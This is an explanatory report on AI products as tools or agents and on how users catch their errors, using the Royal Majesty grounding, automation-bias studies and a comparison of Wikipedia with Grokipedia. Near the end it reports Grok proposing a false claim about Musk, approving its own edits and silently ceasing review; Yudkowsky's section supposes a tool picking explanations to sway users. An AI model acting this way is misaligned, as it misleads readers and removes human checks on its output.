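# AI products as tools or agents, and how users catch their errors

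## What separates a tool from an agent

AI products differ in how much they leave to their users. Some only supply information, as an encyclopedia, a search engine or a chatbot does when it answers a question. Others carry out work, such as steering a car along a motorway or buying a plane ticket, while the user watches or does something else. Writers on AI usually use "tool" for a product that only informs or helps and "agent" for one that acts on its own. They have disagreed since at least 2012 about where the boundary lies and whether agents will displace tools. The boundary matters in practice because all of these products make errors, and a user who has only read a wrong answer is better off than one whose money has already been spent.

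### One trip, four products

Consider a traveller who has to get to the airport. Four products could help, and each takes over a different part of the job.

| Product | Who picks the route | Who steers and brakes | What the traveller still does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paper map | Traveller | Traveller | Everything but the surveying |
| Route planner | Planner proposes, traveller accepts or refuses | Traveller | Judges the proposal, drives |
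| Driver-assistance system | Traveller | Car | Watches the road, takes over when needed |
| Driverless taxi | Taxi | Taxi | Names the destination |

The map's publisher decided which roads to print, but nothing about this particular trip. A route planner scores possible routes and shows one, which the traveller can ignore. The driver-assistance system in the table is an example of partial automation, in which the system steers, accelerates and brakes while the driver must supervise throughout. It continuously makes small choices about lane position and the gap to the car ahead, but plays no part in where the car is going. In a driverless taxi, the passenger names a destination and can then do little more than ask the car to stop.

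A product can take over deciding without acting, or acting without deciding. The route planner takes over most of a decision but performs no action on the road, while driver assistance performs the actions but doesn't choose the route. The four products therefore don't form a sequence in which each takes over everything the previous one did and a little more.

In this report, a *tool* is a product that supplies output or help and leaves each decision and action to its user. A *resource* is a tool that people consult for information, such as an encyclopedia or a search engine. An *agent* is a product that chooses and carries out steps toward a goal without the user deciding each one. *Autonomy* is how much a product decides and does without its user. It comes in degrees, and researchers have proposed levels of it for software agents. The map and the route planner are resources, and the taxi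 is an agent. Driver assistance is an agent for the narrow job of keeping its lane and its distance, but it has little autonomy because a person has to be ready to overrule it at any second. A product "decides" something when its computation settles the matter and no person does. The word doesn't imply that the product has a mind.

### Karnofsky's distinction and two replies

*Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (2012), by Holden Karnofsky, contains the best-known statement of the distinction between tools and agents. Karnofsky helped run GiveWell, a charity evaluator, and was explaining why it would not recommend donations to the institute, which worked on the safety of future, very capable AI. One of Karnofsky's complaints was that the institute had neglected this distinction.

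Karnofsky's example of a tool was Google Maps, which considers several routes, scores each for things like distance and likely traffic, and displays the best one. A user who dislikes the route can ignore it or change the settings. Karnofsky then described a tool and an agent as two-step programs. Both first calculate which action A would maximize some parameter P, given a data set D. The agent then executes A, while the tool summarizes the calculation for the user, including A, its likely intermediate effects and other actions that would also score well.

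A tool and an agent differ in the final step, which a programmer can usually swap. Watson, the IBM program that played the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, ran in what Karnofsky called agent mode on air, but it could as easily have displayed its top candidate answers with a score beside each. Karnofsky thought that practically all existing software could run as a tool and that this ought to be the "default picture" for far more capable AI as well. A tool would also be safer, since misleading the reader would serve no purpose in a program that only reports a calculation. Karnofsky conceded that a tool might need to collect data, and suggested letting it skip particular steps of human review once those steps had proved to work as intended. An AI product could gradually turn from a tool into an agent this way, as it skips more confirmations.

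Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'* (2012), written from inside the institute, criticized the step in which a tool summarizes its calculation for the user. Suppose Deep Blue, the chess computer, recommends a pawn move and the player asks why. The full answer is a search tree of billions of move sequences. Or suppose a program proposes a DNA sequence for a protein that cures cancer, and no human can verify unaided that the protein will fold as predicted. In both cases the user nominally makes the decision but takes the answer on faith. Yudkowsky argued that requiring understandable explanations doesn't solve this, because the program must then select explanations by their effect on the user, and an explanation can do well on that measure and still lead to harm.

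Even when a route planner shows a single route, users can't see some of the choices behind it. Yudkowsky pointed out that a planner cannot examine every possible route, and that faster search methods such as weighted A* guarantee only a route within a known factor of the best one. With a factor of 1.2, the screen could show a 36-minute route when a 30-minute one exists, and the user would see nothing wrong.

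Yudkowsky also disputed the idea that software normally makes suggestions. A computer reallocates its memory without asking, a car adjusts its own fuel mix, and trading programs place orders within microseconds. People notice the software that does ask, because it needs their input. Elsewhere, getting human advice tends to be more trouble than it is worth. Yudkowsky observed that AI programmers were more interested in self-driving cars than in "just" doing Google Maps.

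The pseudonymous essayist Gwern turned this into a general forecast in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, arguing that people want to reach their destination without driving, rather than get good driving directions. Part of the argument rests on Amdahl's law, under which the steps that can't be sped up limit how much faster a whole process can get. If a human accounts for a share *h* of the time each decision takes, improving the machine can make the whole process at most 1/*h* times as fast. For example, a trading program whose human overseer causes half the delay can at best double its speed.

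According to Gwern's history of chess played by human-computer teams, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves and used the computer to catch blunders. Later, players who were not grandmasters did well by choosing among the computer's suggestions. From around 2007, victories increasingly came from human mistakes, some as trivial as a misclick.

Gwern also argued that a system gives better answers when it can act. A system that can choose which data to examine, consult a database, or run an experiment will learn more than one that has to take its data as given. An agent can always behave like a tool by only reporting, so the best agent should never do worse than the best tool, provided it has learned when not to act.

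That proviso matters a lot, because an agent that acts when it should only have reported can do damage with no user in between. The arithmetic also applies less widely than it seems to, since it matters only where people are slow compared with the machine, as in trading. If booking a trip takes twenty minutes and the traveller needs ten seconds to approve the payment, removing the approval saves less than one per cent of the time. Gwern acknowledged that regulation and the fear of rare disasters might slow or even stop the adoption of agents in places, but expected the pressure to adopt them to remain.

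By 2026 the market largely supported Gwern's argument. AI companies sold agents that wrote software, browsed the web and made purchases, and driverless taxis carried paying passengers in several cities. But many of those AI companies still offered their models as tools too, in the form of chatbots that answered a question and then waited.

### One language model, two jobs

The argument has since moved to language models, programs that learn statistical patterns from enormous amounts of text and use them to generate new text. An example helps to separate the current positions. A traveller asks a language model how to reach Oslo for a meeting on Friday morning, then buys a ticket on an airline's website. A month later, the traveller gives the same model, unchanged, a browser and a payment card and tells it to book a similar trip. The model picks a flight and a hotel and pays for both.

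On one view, the AI is a tool both times. Margaryan (2025), in *AI is not an agent*, contrasts three ways of seeing AI, as a competitor, a collaborator and a tool, and defends the last. Margaryan argues that agency requires forethought, intention and the capacity to monitor and reflect on one's own conduct, which machines currently lack. The only agent in the Oslo story is then the traveller, who wants to be at the meeting. This view is useful because it attributes the goal to a person, and Margaryan draws on the philosopher Thomas Fuchs to warn that talk of machine agency hands power to whoever designs and controls the machines. The view is less helpful for deciding how closely to watch the AI, because calling both jobs tool use leaves out the fact that no person chose the flight on the later trip.

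In *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (2025), the political scientist Henry Farrell, the psychologist Alison Gopnik and colleagues argue that large models let people use information that others have accumulated, as print, library catalogs and internet search do. The models also reorganize that information, much as a market compresses many economic details into a price. Shalizi (2025), a co-author, writes that language models are "not so much minds as a new form of information retrieval".

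This suits the question about Oslo very well and even suggests where the answer is likely to go wrong. Farrell and colleagues expect models to be most accurate on what is common in their training data and least accurate on what is rare or new, so the answer will probably be right about the main flight connections but may be wrong about last month's change to the airport bus. The philosophy paper *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* (2024) tests the comparison by examining whether a model's words refer to things only by borrowing from human authors. If they don't, the model does more than pass on existing knowledge.

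Booking a flight is harder to fit into this account. Farrell and colleagues themselves distinguish large models from "more agentive systems", and library catalogs don't buy tickets. In *AI as Social Technology*, Farrell and Shalizi (2026) restate the position and say that thinking of large models as self-motivated agents in the making is a category error. But a program can book a flight without having motives. The comparison with bureaucracy, which both papers also make, probably fits this case better than the comparison with libraries, because an office can refuse a permit without anyone supposing that it has motives.

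Margaryan was replying to an interview with the historian Yuval Noah Harari, who takes the opposite view. Harari calls AI an agent because it makes decisions. At Davos in January 2026, according to the transcript in Digital Watch's *An Honest Conversation on AI and Humanity* (2026), he compared AI to a knife that itself chooses whether to cut salad or commit murder. In an earlier interview, which the IMF (2024) published, he contrasted AI with an atom bomb, which cannot choose its target. Harari also distinguishes agency from automation. In Morning Calm's *Historian Yuval Noah Harari* (2025), an espresso machine that works at the press of a button is only an automated device. It would count as AI if it had observed its owner for weeks, brewed a cup unasked, and invented a new drink the next day.

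The booking passes this test easily. The answer about Oslo is a harder case. Harari's interviewer, the evolutionary biologist Dayk Jang, objected, in essence, that people can still reject a recommendation and still set the goal. Harari replied that in a city like Seoul people now often follow a navigation app with little thought. Gwern had similarly noticed that so many drivers obey route planners that the planners change the traffic. Both observations matter, and psychologists have studied the causes of this kind of over-trust, but they describe how drivers behave. Drivers still control the steering wheel and can choose a different route at the next junction, whereas the traveller may be unable to reverse a non-refundable hotel payment.

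A fourth answer is that the label depends on how people deploy the model. Schmitz and Bryson (2025), in *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies*, reject the choice between "tool" and "more-than-tool" as a false dichotomy. They examine who answers for a decision in a public office, and trace gaps in responsibility to design decisions in both the software and the institution that uses it. On this view, the relevant differences between the two jobs in the Oslo trip are the browser, the card, and whether the company put a confirmation screen before the payment. Timaite and Castelle, in *Agents Without Agency*, also dispute that agency is purely a property of an individual system.

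Some agent-like behaviour comes from the model itself, not just from how it is deployed. Schmitz and Bryson acknowledge that general-purpose models don't fit easily into the idea of a tool, which normally has a particular purpose. Gwern was struck by how well GPT-3, an early language model that had only learned to predict text, could imitate an agent. Still, a model that can only put words on a screen cannot itself charge the traveller's card, however well it imitates an agent.

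The definitions given earlier therefore follow the deployment view. The same model is a tool when it answers the question about Oslo and an agent when it books the trip, whether or not it has intentions. Marketing is a poor guide to this distinction. ISPR's *AI agents are not your “coworkers”* (2026) calls describing an agent as an employee a branding exercise, and a convenient one when something goes wrong. Legal categories may differ from those used in marketing or philosophy.

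### Five questions for every product

Users can't tell how they would discover a product's errors just from knowing whether it is a tool or an agent. Five questions about each product give them a better idea. The questions were devised for this reference and are not an established test.

1. Who decides? The traveller chose the flight after reading the model's answer. When the model did the booking, it chose.
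2. Who acts? Either the traveller pays on the airline's website, or the model pays with the traveller's card.
3. What would reveal an error? A wrong departure time in the answer shows up on the airline's own page, which the traveller has to visit anyway. A booking for the wrong Friday looks just like a booking for the right one until somebody reads the date.
4. What does a check cost? Reading the confirmation takes a minute. Finding out whether a better flight existed means repeating the search, which is the work the traveller wanted to avoid.
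5. How long does the user have before harm? With the wrong Friday, perhaps until the airline stops giving refunds. With a car drifting out of its lane, perhaps a second or two.

The answers to the last three questions affect whether an error is *catchable*, meaning that the user can notice and correct it before it does harm, with no more effort than they are willing to make. One answer can make an error easier to catch while another makes it harder. A driver can check the lane with a glance but has to do it in time, while a traveller may have a week to check the date but never think to do it.

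## The Royal Majesty: how people come to over-trust a machine

Trained people can miss an error for more than a day even with the evidence in front of them and an easy way to check it. This happened on the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, which ran aground near Nantucket Island, Massachusetts, on the evening of 10 June 1995 with 1,509 people aboard. The ship was about 17 nautical miles from where its officers thought it was. Nobody was hurt, but repairs and lost revenue cost about $7 million. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the voyage almost minute by minute in *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997).

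### A failure that looked like normal operation

The ship left Bermuda for Boston at about noon on 9 June. Its autopilot followed a programmed track and corrected for wind and current, using positions from a GPS receiver. About 52 minutes after departure, the cable to the receiver's antenna separated at the connector. The satellite positions came back briefly and then disappeared for the rest of the voyage. The receiver switched to dead reckoning, which estimates a ship's position from its last known position, its heading and its speed. These estimates did not include the sideways push of the wind, which blew from the east-northeast throughout the voyage. The ship drifted 17 miles in 33½ hours, or about half a knot, which is much slower than walking pace.

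The receiver did signal the change. It chirped for one second, showed the letters "DR" and "SOL" on a screen about three inches high, and marked its outgoing data as invalid. It also closed a switch that could have set off an external alarm, but the installer had not connected one. The receiver was in the chart room, behind the console where the officer on watch normally sat. The autopilot did not respond to the "invalid" mark because its manufacturer, STN Atlas, had not programmed it to check for one. STN Atlas expected a GPS receiver without satellites to send blanks or stop sending. Raytheon, which made the receiver, expected any connected device to read the mark.

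The autopilot also had an alarm, which sounded loudly if the GPS position differed by more than 200 metres from a dead-reckoned position that the autopilot calculated independently. With the antenna disconnected, however, both positions came from the same compass and speed log. They therefore agreed, so the alarm did not sound and the map display showed the ship on its track.

The NTSB called this a "silent" failure. A *silent failure* leaves a product looking and behaving as if it were working. If the map had gone blank, the officers would have had to find their position some other way. In *Ironies of Automation*, a short paper on industrial control rooms, Bainbridge (1983) had warned that automatic control can hide a fault by correcting for its effects until they are beyond control, and advised that "automatic systems should fail obviously".

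### What the officers had in front of them

Every hour the officer on watch plotted the ship's position on a paper chart. The coordinates came from the GPS receiver, so the chart was bound to agree with the map display and could not serve as an independent check. The screen from which the officers copied the numbers also showed "DR" and "SOL". All of them testified that they hadn't seen the letters, although they knew what the letters meant. Bainbridge had described this weakness too. Making operators keep a log is a classic way to hold their attention, but people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

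The officers could have checked the GPS against Loran-C, a radio navigation system in the same room. It was working, and it used stations on land rather than satellites. The chief officer testified that he compared the two systems at 17:00 and 18:00 on the second day and found them about a mile apart, though by then the ship must have been well over ten miles off its track. The second officer said he regarded Loran-C as a backup and did not use it to verify the GPS. The investigators concluded that nobody had deliberately cross-checked the two.

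Evidence from outside the ship came only in the last four hours. At about 18:45 the chief officer saw an object on the radar where he expected the buoy at the entrance to the Boston traffic lanes. It was probably a different buoy, about 15 miles from the right one, that marked a wreck. He couldn't identify it by eye because of glare from the setting sun, and he believed, based on the displays, that he didn't need to.

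The second officer took over at 20:00. About half an hour later the lookouts reported a yellow light and then several high red lights. The red lights were on radio towers on Nantucket, which ships in the traffic lanes can't normally see. The officer acknowledged the reports and did nothing. He never saw the next buoy, but told the ship's master that he had. He later explained that he had "checked the GPS and was on track" and that perhaps the radar had not detected the buoy. Shortly after 22:10 a lookout reported blue and white water dead ahead. The ship veered at 22:20 and grounded five minutes later, just after the master had switched on a second radar and seen Nantucket less than ten miles away.

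The depth alarm might have given as much as 40 minutes' warning, but it was useless because it was still on its harbour setting of zero.

### Omission, commission and complacency

*Automation bias* leads to two kinds of error. In an error of omission, people miss a problem because the system didn't flag it, as when the officers failed to notice the lost satellite signal. In an error of commission, people follow wrong automated advice without checking it, or despite evidence against it. The officers came closer to this second kind when they accepted the wrong buoy because the map showed the ship on track.

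The two officers also made different mistakes. *What is wrong with automation bias* (2026), a philosophy paper, separates a weak form of the bias, in which people don't consult the contrary evidence, from a strong form, in which they know about it and override it. The chief officer showed the weak form when he left the buoy unidentified. The second officer heard the lookouts' reports but kept trusting the map, which is closer to the strong form.

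*Automation complacency* means monitoring a system less because it usually works. The *Royal Majesty*'s GPS had been reliable for about three years, and the NTSB thought the officers might have concluded that they no longer needed a second source. In the past, a poor GPS signal had usually made the map jump about and set off the autopilot's alarm. The officers came to rely on that alarm, which was meant as a backup, instead of looking at the receiver. On this voyage they wrongly took the alarm's silence as a sign that all was well.

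Describing an error as "over-reliance" can leave out this kind of history. Alberdi et al. (2009) argue that the term encourages people to misunderstand why users miss what an alerting system fails to flag, and that training, the usual remedy, doesn't address every cause. The NTSB named the officers' "overreliance" as a probable cause, but it also listed the design of the bridge system and the company's poor training.

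### Eighty students and an unreliable aid

A single accident can't show how common these errors are, because nobody investigates the voyages on which officers trusted the GPS and arrived safely. Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick ran the classic laboratory test, published in 1999 as *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* Skitka gives the details in *Automation*, a report to NASA. Eighty students used a simple flight simulator, keeping a moving target centred with a joystick while responding to 100 events, such as a gauge entering its red zone. Half had a computer aid that announced events and recommended what to do. The experimenters told these students that the aid was imperfect but the gauges and other instruments were always right.

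Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six events it failed to announce, while students without it missed 0.18. On six other events, the aid gave wrong advice that the instruments contradicted, and students followed it 3.92 times on average. Only one student never followed the wrong advice, and 23 per cent followed it all six times.

The students with the aid did better overall than those without it, with 88.67 correct responses out of 100 against 83.68, though Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) treated the experiment as a warning about cockpit design. They gave about 11 more correct responses on the 88 events that the aid handled correctly and about 6 fewer on the 12 where it failed. Whether such an aid is worth having depends on how serious the errors are in each group of events. Five extra correct responses would not justify the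 aid if one of the missed events were an engine fire.

Perhaps the most surprising result is that the students underrated the aid. It was right 94 per cent of the time, both in announcing events and in its recommendations, but they put its reliability at only about 82 per cent. They still followed it when the gauges showed that it was wrong. *Reliance* is what people do with a product's output, and it can differ from what they think of the product. Telling users that a product makes mistakes may therefore change their opinion more than their behaviour.

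Attention probably explains part of this. The joystick task never stopped, so looking at the gauges always took attention away from it. In their 2010 review of this research, Parasuraman and Manzey treated complacency and bias as overlapping problems of attention and found both in experts as well as beginners.

Later work with AI suggests the same. *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration* (Romeo and Conti, 2025) reviewed 35 studies because earlier reviews had mostly dealt with older kinds of computer assistance. The medical review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish the product's credibility, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7 per cent of mammograms correctly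 when the suggestion was right and 19.8 per cent when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the figures were 82.3 and 45.5 per cent, so experience reduced the effect but didn't prevent it. Because the errors were planted and frequent, these figures don't give a rate for ordinary clinical work.

### Why supervising a machine is difficult

The officers may not have been able to stay attentive through a four-hour watch. Bainbridge cited vigilance studies showing that after about half an hour, even a highly motivated person can't keep watching a display on which very little happens. Drivers who supervise a car that steers itself face a similar demand.

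Bainbridge also pointed out that companies install automatic control because it does the job better than the operator, and then ask the operator to check that it is doing the job properly. If the computer weighs more factors than a person can, and faster, the person can only judge whether its decisions seem acceptable. The same difficulty arises in Yudkowsky's example of the chess computer. The operator's skills also fade from lack of use, even though taking over in an emergency requires more skill than routine work.

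Norman (1989), in *The "Problem" of Automation*, blamed the lack of warning from automated systems rather than automation itself. In 1985 a China Airlines 747 slowly lost power in one engine. The autopilot compensated until it reached its limit, and the aircraft then rolled and dived 31,500 feet before the crew recovered it. Norman argued that a human copilot at the controls would probably have remarked early on that the plane needed more and more correction.

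Norman's other evidence came from a 1979 commuter plane crash on Cape Cod that involved no automation. The captain had become incapacitated, possibly by a heart attack. The first officer noticed that the approach was too low but not that anything was wrong with the captain, who rarely answered callouts anyway. When United Airlines had captains feign subtle incapacitation in a simulator, a quarter of the aircraft hit the "ground", which suggests that people can over-trust a silent colleague as well as a silent machine.

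Norman's argument fits the unread letters in the chart room well, but not the whole case. The 747's autopilot was making larger and larger corrections, which it could in principle have reported. The ship's autopilot registered nothing unusual, because it treated the estimated positions as satellite positions. To give useful feedback, it would have had to check for the "invalid" mark or compare the GPS with something independent, such as Loran-C. The NTSB recommended both, along with critical alarms that continue until somebody silences them. The officers had seen "DR" and "SOL" during so many brief faults that they had perhaps learned to ignore them, which gives some support to Norman's warning against adding ever more alarms.

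In a later essay, Norman summed up the 1989 argument by writing that automation is most dangerous when it is "mostly there", because the people supervising it become complacent over hundreds or thousands of uneventful hours.

### When a check is worth its cost

Checking less as a product improves isn't always a mistake. Some invented numbers illustrate why. Let *e* be the share of a product's outputs that are wrong, *d* the chance that a check finds an error if there is one, *L* the loss from an uncaught error, and *c* the cost of a check. On average a check saves *e·d·L*, so it pays when

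*e·d·L* > *c*.

Suppose that *d* is 0.9, *L* is 50 and *c* is 2, with *L* and *c* in minutes of work. If 10 per cent of outputs are wrong, a check saves 4.5 minutes on average and takes 2, so it is worth doing. If 2 per cent are wrong, it saves only 0.9 minutes, so it isn't worth doing. The break-even error rate is *c*/(*d·L*), or about 4.4 per cent.

If the user checks only a share *k* of the outputs, chosen at random, the share of outputs with an uncaught error is *e*(1 − *kd*).

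| Error rate *e* | Share checked *k* | Uncaught errors per 100 outputs |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 80% | 2.8 |
| 4% | 10% | 3.6 |
| 2% | 10% | 1.8 |

A better product can therefore leave fewer or more uncaught errors. If users cut their checking from 80 to 10 per cent, the error rate has to fall from 10 to about 3 per cent before fewer errors get through.

Users of the product with a 4 per cent error rate are right to skip the check if they count only their own time. Per 100 outputs, they lose 182 minutes to errors and spend 20 checking, while users of the worse product lose 140 and spend 160. The better product therefore saves its users almost 100 minutes, even though more errors get through. If the losses fall on other people, such as a ship's passengers, they are worse off with the better product.

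Users also rarely know a product's real error rate, so they have to act on the one they believe. Someone who thinks a product errs 2 per cent of the time, when it actually errs 10 per cent of the time, will skip checks that would have been worthwhile. Checking less can make this belief even less accurate. If the error rate is 4 per cent and the user checks one output in ten, they will catch an error about once in 280 outputs. If the other errors do no visible harm, the product will seem about ten times as reliable as it is.

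The formula assumes a steady error rate, but the GPS on the *Royal Majesty* went from being almost always right to being wrong at every reading, so its three good years did not predict its accuracy on the second day of the voyage. The officers checked regularly, but they did so by plotting GPS positions on a chart, which could not reveal this error, so *d* was practically zero. The Loran-C receiver could have revealed it, and the officers were already in the chart room when they plotted the positions. If reading the receiver had cost a dollar of an officer's time, with *d* at 0.9 and a loss of $7 million, the check would have been worth making at an error rate as low as about one in six million.

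### Giving up on a good machine

People also make the opposite mistake and abandon a product that would have served them well. *AI-induced deskilling in orthopedic surgery*, a medical paper, traces the terms for both mistakes to Parasuraman and Riley's 1997 analysis, which separated *misuse*, over-reliance on automation, from *disuse*, neglect of automation that would help. In the best-known demonstration of disuse, Dietvorst and colleagues found in 2015 that people who had watched a forecasting algorithm make mistakes became less willing to use it, even if they had also seen it do better than a human forecaster. *Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice*, a study of trainee teachers, notes, however, that responses to algorithmic advice range from aversion after observed errors to appreciation.

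Disuse can lower accuracy. Going by Skitka's results, a student who switched off the aid after its first wrong recommendation could have expected about five fewer correct responses per 100 events. One visible error is also weak evidence against a product. Even if only 2 per cent of its outputs are wrong, there is about an even chance of at least one error in the first 35, so a user who gives up on products at the first mistake will soon give up on nearly all of them.

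In their 2004 review of trust in automation, Lee and See used *calibration* to mean the match between trust and a system's real abilities. *College students' metacognitive awareness of generative-AI reliance* states that the aim is appropriate reliance and that more trust is not always better. To rely on a product appropriately, users need to know the conditions in which it fails, as well as how much to trust it overall. The *Royal Majesty*'s officers had good reason to trust a GPS receiver with a working antenna, but they also needed to know what the receiver and the autopilot would do without one. STN Atlas offered classroom and simulator training on its system, but the cruise line had not bought any.

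## Wikipedia and AI-written encyclopedias

Jimmy Wales and Larry Sanger founded Wikipedia in 2001 as an encyclopedia that almost anyone can edit. By late 2026 it had 68 million articles in more than 300 languages, which volunteers write and maintain. It is a resource rather than an agent. Most of its footnotes lead to a second source, but readers rarely check it, just as the officers of the *Royal Majesty* didn't use the second source of information in the same room. Many errors still get fixed because a few people check the articles for everyone else. Grokipedia, an encyclopedia written by a language model, launched in October 2025 and operates without most of those checkers.

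### How an open encyclopedia exposes its errors

Suppose a Wikipedia article gives the wrong year for a battle. A numbered footnote after the sentence should lead to a source, usually with a link, where a reader can check the year. The "history" tab lists every past version, so anyone can find the edit that introduced the mistake and restore the earlier text. Editors who disagree about the year can argue on the article's public talk page. If they can't agree, they can put a banner at the top of the article that warns of missing sources or a possible hoax. Every reader also sees the same page, so a historian who corrects the year corrects it for all later readers.

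None of this helps unless someone checks for errors. An article about Jar'Edo Wens, an invented Aboriginal Australian god, stayed on Wikipedia for more than nine years. According to the South African news site IOL, someone fixed its grammar in 2006 and someone else flagged its lack of sources three years later. An anonymous user tagged it as a possible hoax about five years after that. By then, at least one nonfiction book had listed the god as real.

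### Few readers follow the footnotes

In *Quantifying Engagement with Citations on Wikipedia* (2020), Piccardi, Redi and colleagues measured how often readers consult the sources. They logged clicks on references across English Wikipedia for four weeks in spring 2019, leaving out editors and bots. Readers clicked on a reference in 0.29 per cent of page views. On phones the figure was 0.13 per cent. Over the four weeks, 93 per cent of the cited links received no clicks.

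Readers don't always click a reference to check a fact. They clicked references more than twice as often in short articles as in long ones, and more often in poor articles than in good ones, which suggests that many wanted further information rather than verification. But the logs miss readers who check a fact by searching elsewhere. Even so, checks would have to be more than 30 times as common as clicks to occur in a tenth of page views.

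Only a tiny share of Wikipedia's readers click on references, but that is still a lot of people. *Navigating Knowledge* (2025), a review of research on how people read Wikipedia, reports more than 14 million clicks on references in one month of 2019.

A few readers who check a shared page can be enough to protect the rest. Suppose, as an invented example, that one reader in 1,000 notices a certain error and corrects it. The error will mislead about 1,000 people on average before someone fixes it, which takes about ten days on a page with 100 views a day and about eleven months on a page with three. Suppose instead that a chatbot gives the same wrong answer privately to each person who asks. One person in 1,000 still notices, but that person's correction doesn't reach the other 999, or anyone who asks later. The next answer may also be worded differently or contain a different error, so there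 is no common text to correct. The company can improve the chatbot, but only if it learns of the error.

The same property makes a shared page dangerous when someone inserts a falsehood, because every reader sees that too.

### How well the few check for the many

One such falsehood was about the American journalist John Seigenthaler, who had worked for Robert Kennedy. In May 2005 an anonymous user created a biography that linked him to the assassinations of both Kennedy brothers. It stayed up for about four months, until a friend of Seigenthaler's came across it. Two other websites had copied the text and left the claims up for three weeks after Wikipedia removed them. Wikipedia then stopped unregistered users from creating articles in its English edition.

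In December 2005 the journal *Nature* published a comparison that seemed much more favourable to Wikipedia. It had sent pairs of science articles, one from Wikipedia and one from *Encyclopaedia Britannica*, to experts without telling them which was which. In the 42 usable reviews, the experts found four serious errors in each encyclopedia. They also found 162 smaller errors, omissions and misleading statements in Wikipedia and 123 in *Britannica*, or about four per article against three.

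Britannica demanded a retraction. It objected that some reviewers had received only excerpts, or text from its yearbook or student edition, and that *Nature* had counted omissions as errors without verifying the reviewers' complaints. *Nature* refused, arguing that because the reviewing was blind, any reviewer mistakes would affect both encyclopedias equally. This answers the complaint about the reviewers better than the one about the excerpts, since an excerpt can leave out something the full article includes. The comparison also covered only scientific subjects that both encyclopedias included. Studies of this kind can't count hoaxes like Jar'Edo Wens because, as IOL pointed out, Britannica has no article on it.

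In *Disinformation on the Web*, Kumar, West and Leskovec (2016) collected 21,218 articles that Wikipedia's editors had flagged as hoaxes and deleted after discussion. Since 2007, experienced volunteers called patrollers have inspected new articles, 80 per cent of them within an hour. Editors flagged 90 per cent of the hoaxes within an hour of this inspection and 92 per cent within a day, but one in a hundred survived for more than a year. The chance of discovery fell sharply after the first day. A hoax that had lasted a day had a 50 per cent chance of lasting at least another month and an 18 per cent chance of lasting another year.

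These figures make Wikipedia look somewhat better than it is, because they leave out undiscovered hoaxes and cover only articles that are entirely false. A false sentence in a mostly accurate article may be harder to find, and Wikipedia has no tag for counting such sentences reliably.

Some hoaxes are more convincing than others. If every reader were equally likely to notice any hoax, as in the example of one reader in 1,000, hoaxes would collect about the same number of views on average before somebody caught them. Kumar and colleagues tested this and found instead that the hoaxes that survived longer also collected more views, and 24 of them passed 10,000.

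An experiment helps explain why. Researchers paired 64 successful hoaxes with genuine articles of similar length and appearance, and asked people to pick the hoax without searching the web or following links. People were right 66 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing, and tended to trust longer articles and those with more links. A computer program reached 86 per cent, but only because it also used the creator's editing record and mentions of the subject in other articles. Using the article's appearance alone, it did no better than chance. Patrollers can check the same outside evidence, but most readers see only the article.

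### Grokipedia and its corrections

Elon Musk's company xAI launched Grokipedia on 27 October 2025 with about 885,000 articles. The articles come from Grok, xAI's language model. Musk considers Wikipedia biased to the left and promised "the truth, the whole truth and nothing but the truth". Triedman and Mantzarlis (2025), in *What did Elon change?*, downloaded almost the whole site in its first days and found that 56 per cent of the articles carried a notice that they were adapted from Wikipedia. Some others were copies without the notice. The article on an Indian power station reproduced Wikipedia's grammatical error "Commissioned on 1996". Copying text this way also copies its errors, and the copy doesn't change automatically when Wikipedia's editors correct the original.

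Grokipedia's pages are shared, like Wikipedia's, so a correction there could also help every later reader. But readers can't edit the pages themselves. They highlight a passage and suggest a change, which Grok approves or rejects. At first the median wait for a decision was about three minutes. By early 2026, according to CJR's *Grok Is Now Editing Itself* (2026), Grok was also submitting more than three-quarters of the suggestions. It accepted about two-thirds of its own and 70 per cent of those from people. On 31 January it proposed adding to Musk's entry that newly released files on Jeffrey Epstein never mentioned Musk, though they mentioned him several times.

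A model that reviews its own suggestions can still reject bad ones, especially if it searches the web for sources. But the suggestion and the review may share an error, like the two positions that the *Royal Majesty*'s autopilot compared.

Grokipedia then also failed silently. DiResta and Robertson (2026), in *Grokipedia Stopped Reviewing Edits in April. It Didn’t Tell Anyone*, found no decisions on suggestions after about 24 April. Readers who reported that SpaceX had gone public in June got no answer, and the article on the company remained out of date. DiResta and Robertson also compared archived copies of about 480 pages from before and after that date and found no changes to the text. The articles still loaded normally, and the form kept accepting suggestions. By August, 13,002 suggestions were awaiting review.

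The public log of suggestions was also unreliable. After an apparent mass rewrite in March, the site began listing many previously approved suggestions as rejected, although several of the changes were still in the articles. On Wikipedia, readers could have found out what happened from the edit history.

### Sources and errors

Triedman and Mantzarlis found that 5.5 per cent of Grokipedia's articles cited at least one source that Wikipedia's editors have blacklisted, compared with 0.6 per cent of the matching Wikipedia articles. Among articles without the adaptation notice, the figures were 11.7 and 0.9 per cent. Using Wikipedia's own blacklist favours Wikipedia, and Triedman works part-time for a branch of the Wikimedia organization. However, reliability ratings from outside Wikipedia also favoured Wikipedia. Sources in the upper range of those ratings made up 21.3 per cent of Grokipedia's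 citations and 27.4 per cent of Wikipedia's.

The difference persisted after a year of rewriting. *Epistemic Substitution* (Mehdizadeh, Khazaee and Hilbert, 2025; updated October 2026) compared 1,000 heavily edited Wikipedia articles with their Grokipedia counterparts. Wikipedia had 34.0 citations per 1,000 words and Grokipedia had 21.8. The share of academic sources was about 2.7 times as high on Wikipedia, while the share of posts, personal blogs and other user-generated material was 4.9 times as high on Grokipedia.

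Neither study measured accuracy, since a blog can be more accurate than a journal article. Saeed and Razniewski (2026), in *LLMpedia*, checked individual claims and found Grokipedia less factual than their own experimental encyclopedia, which a language model wrote from memory. But they checked the claims partly against Wikipedia, so their test can't show whether Wikipedia or Grokipedia is more accurate.

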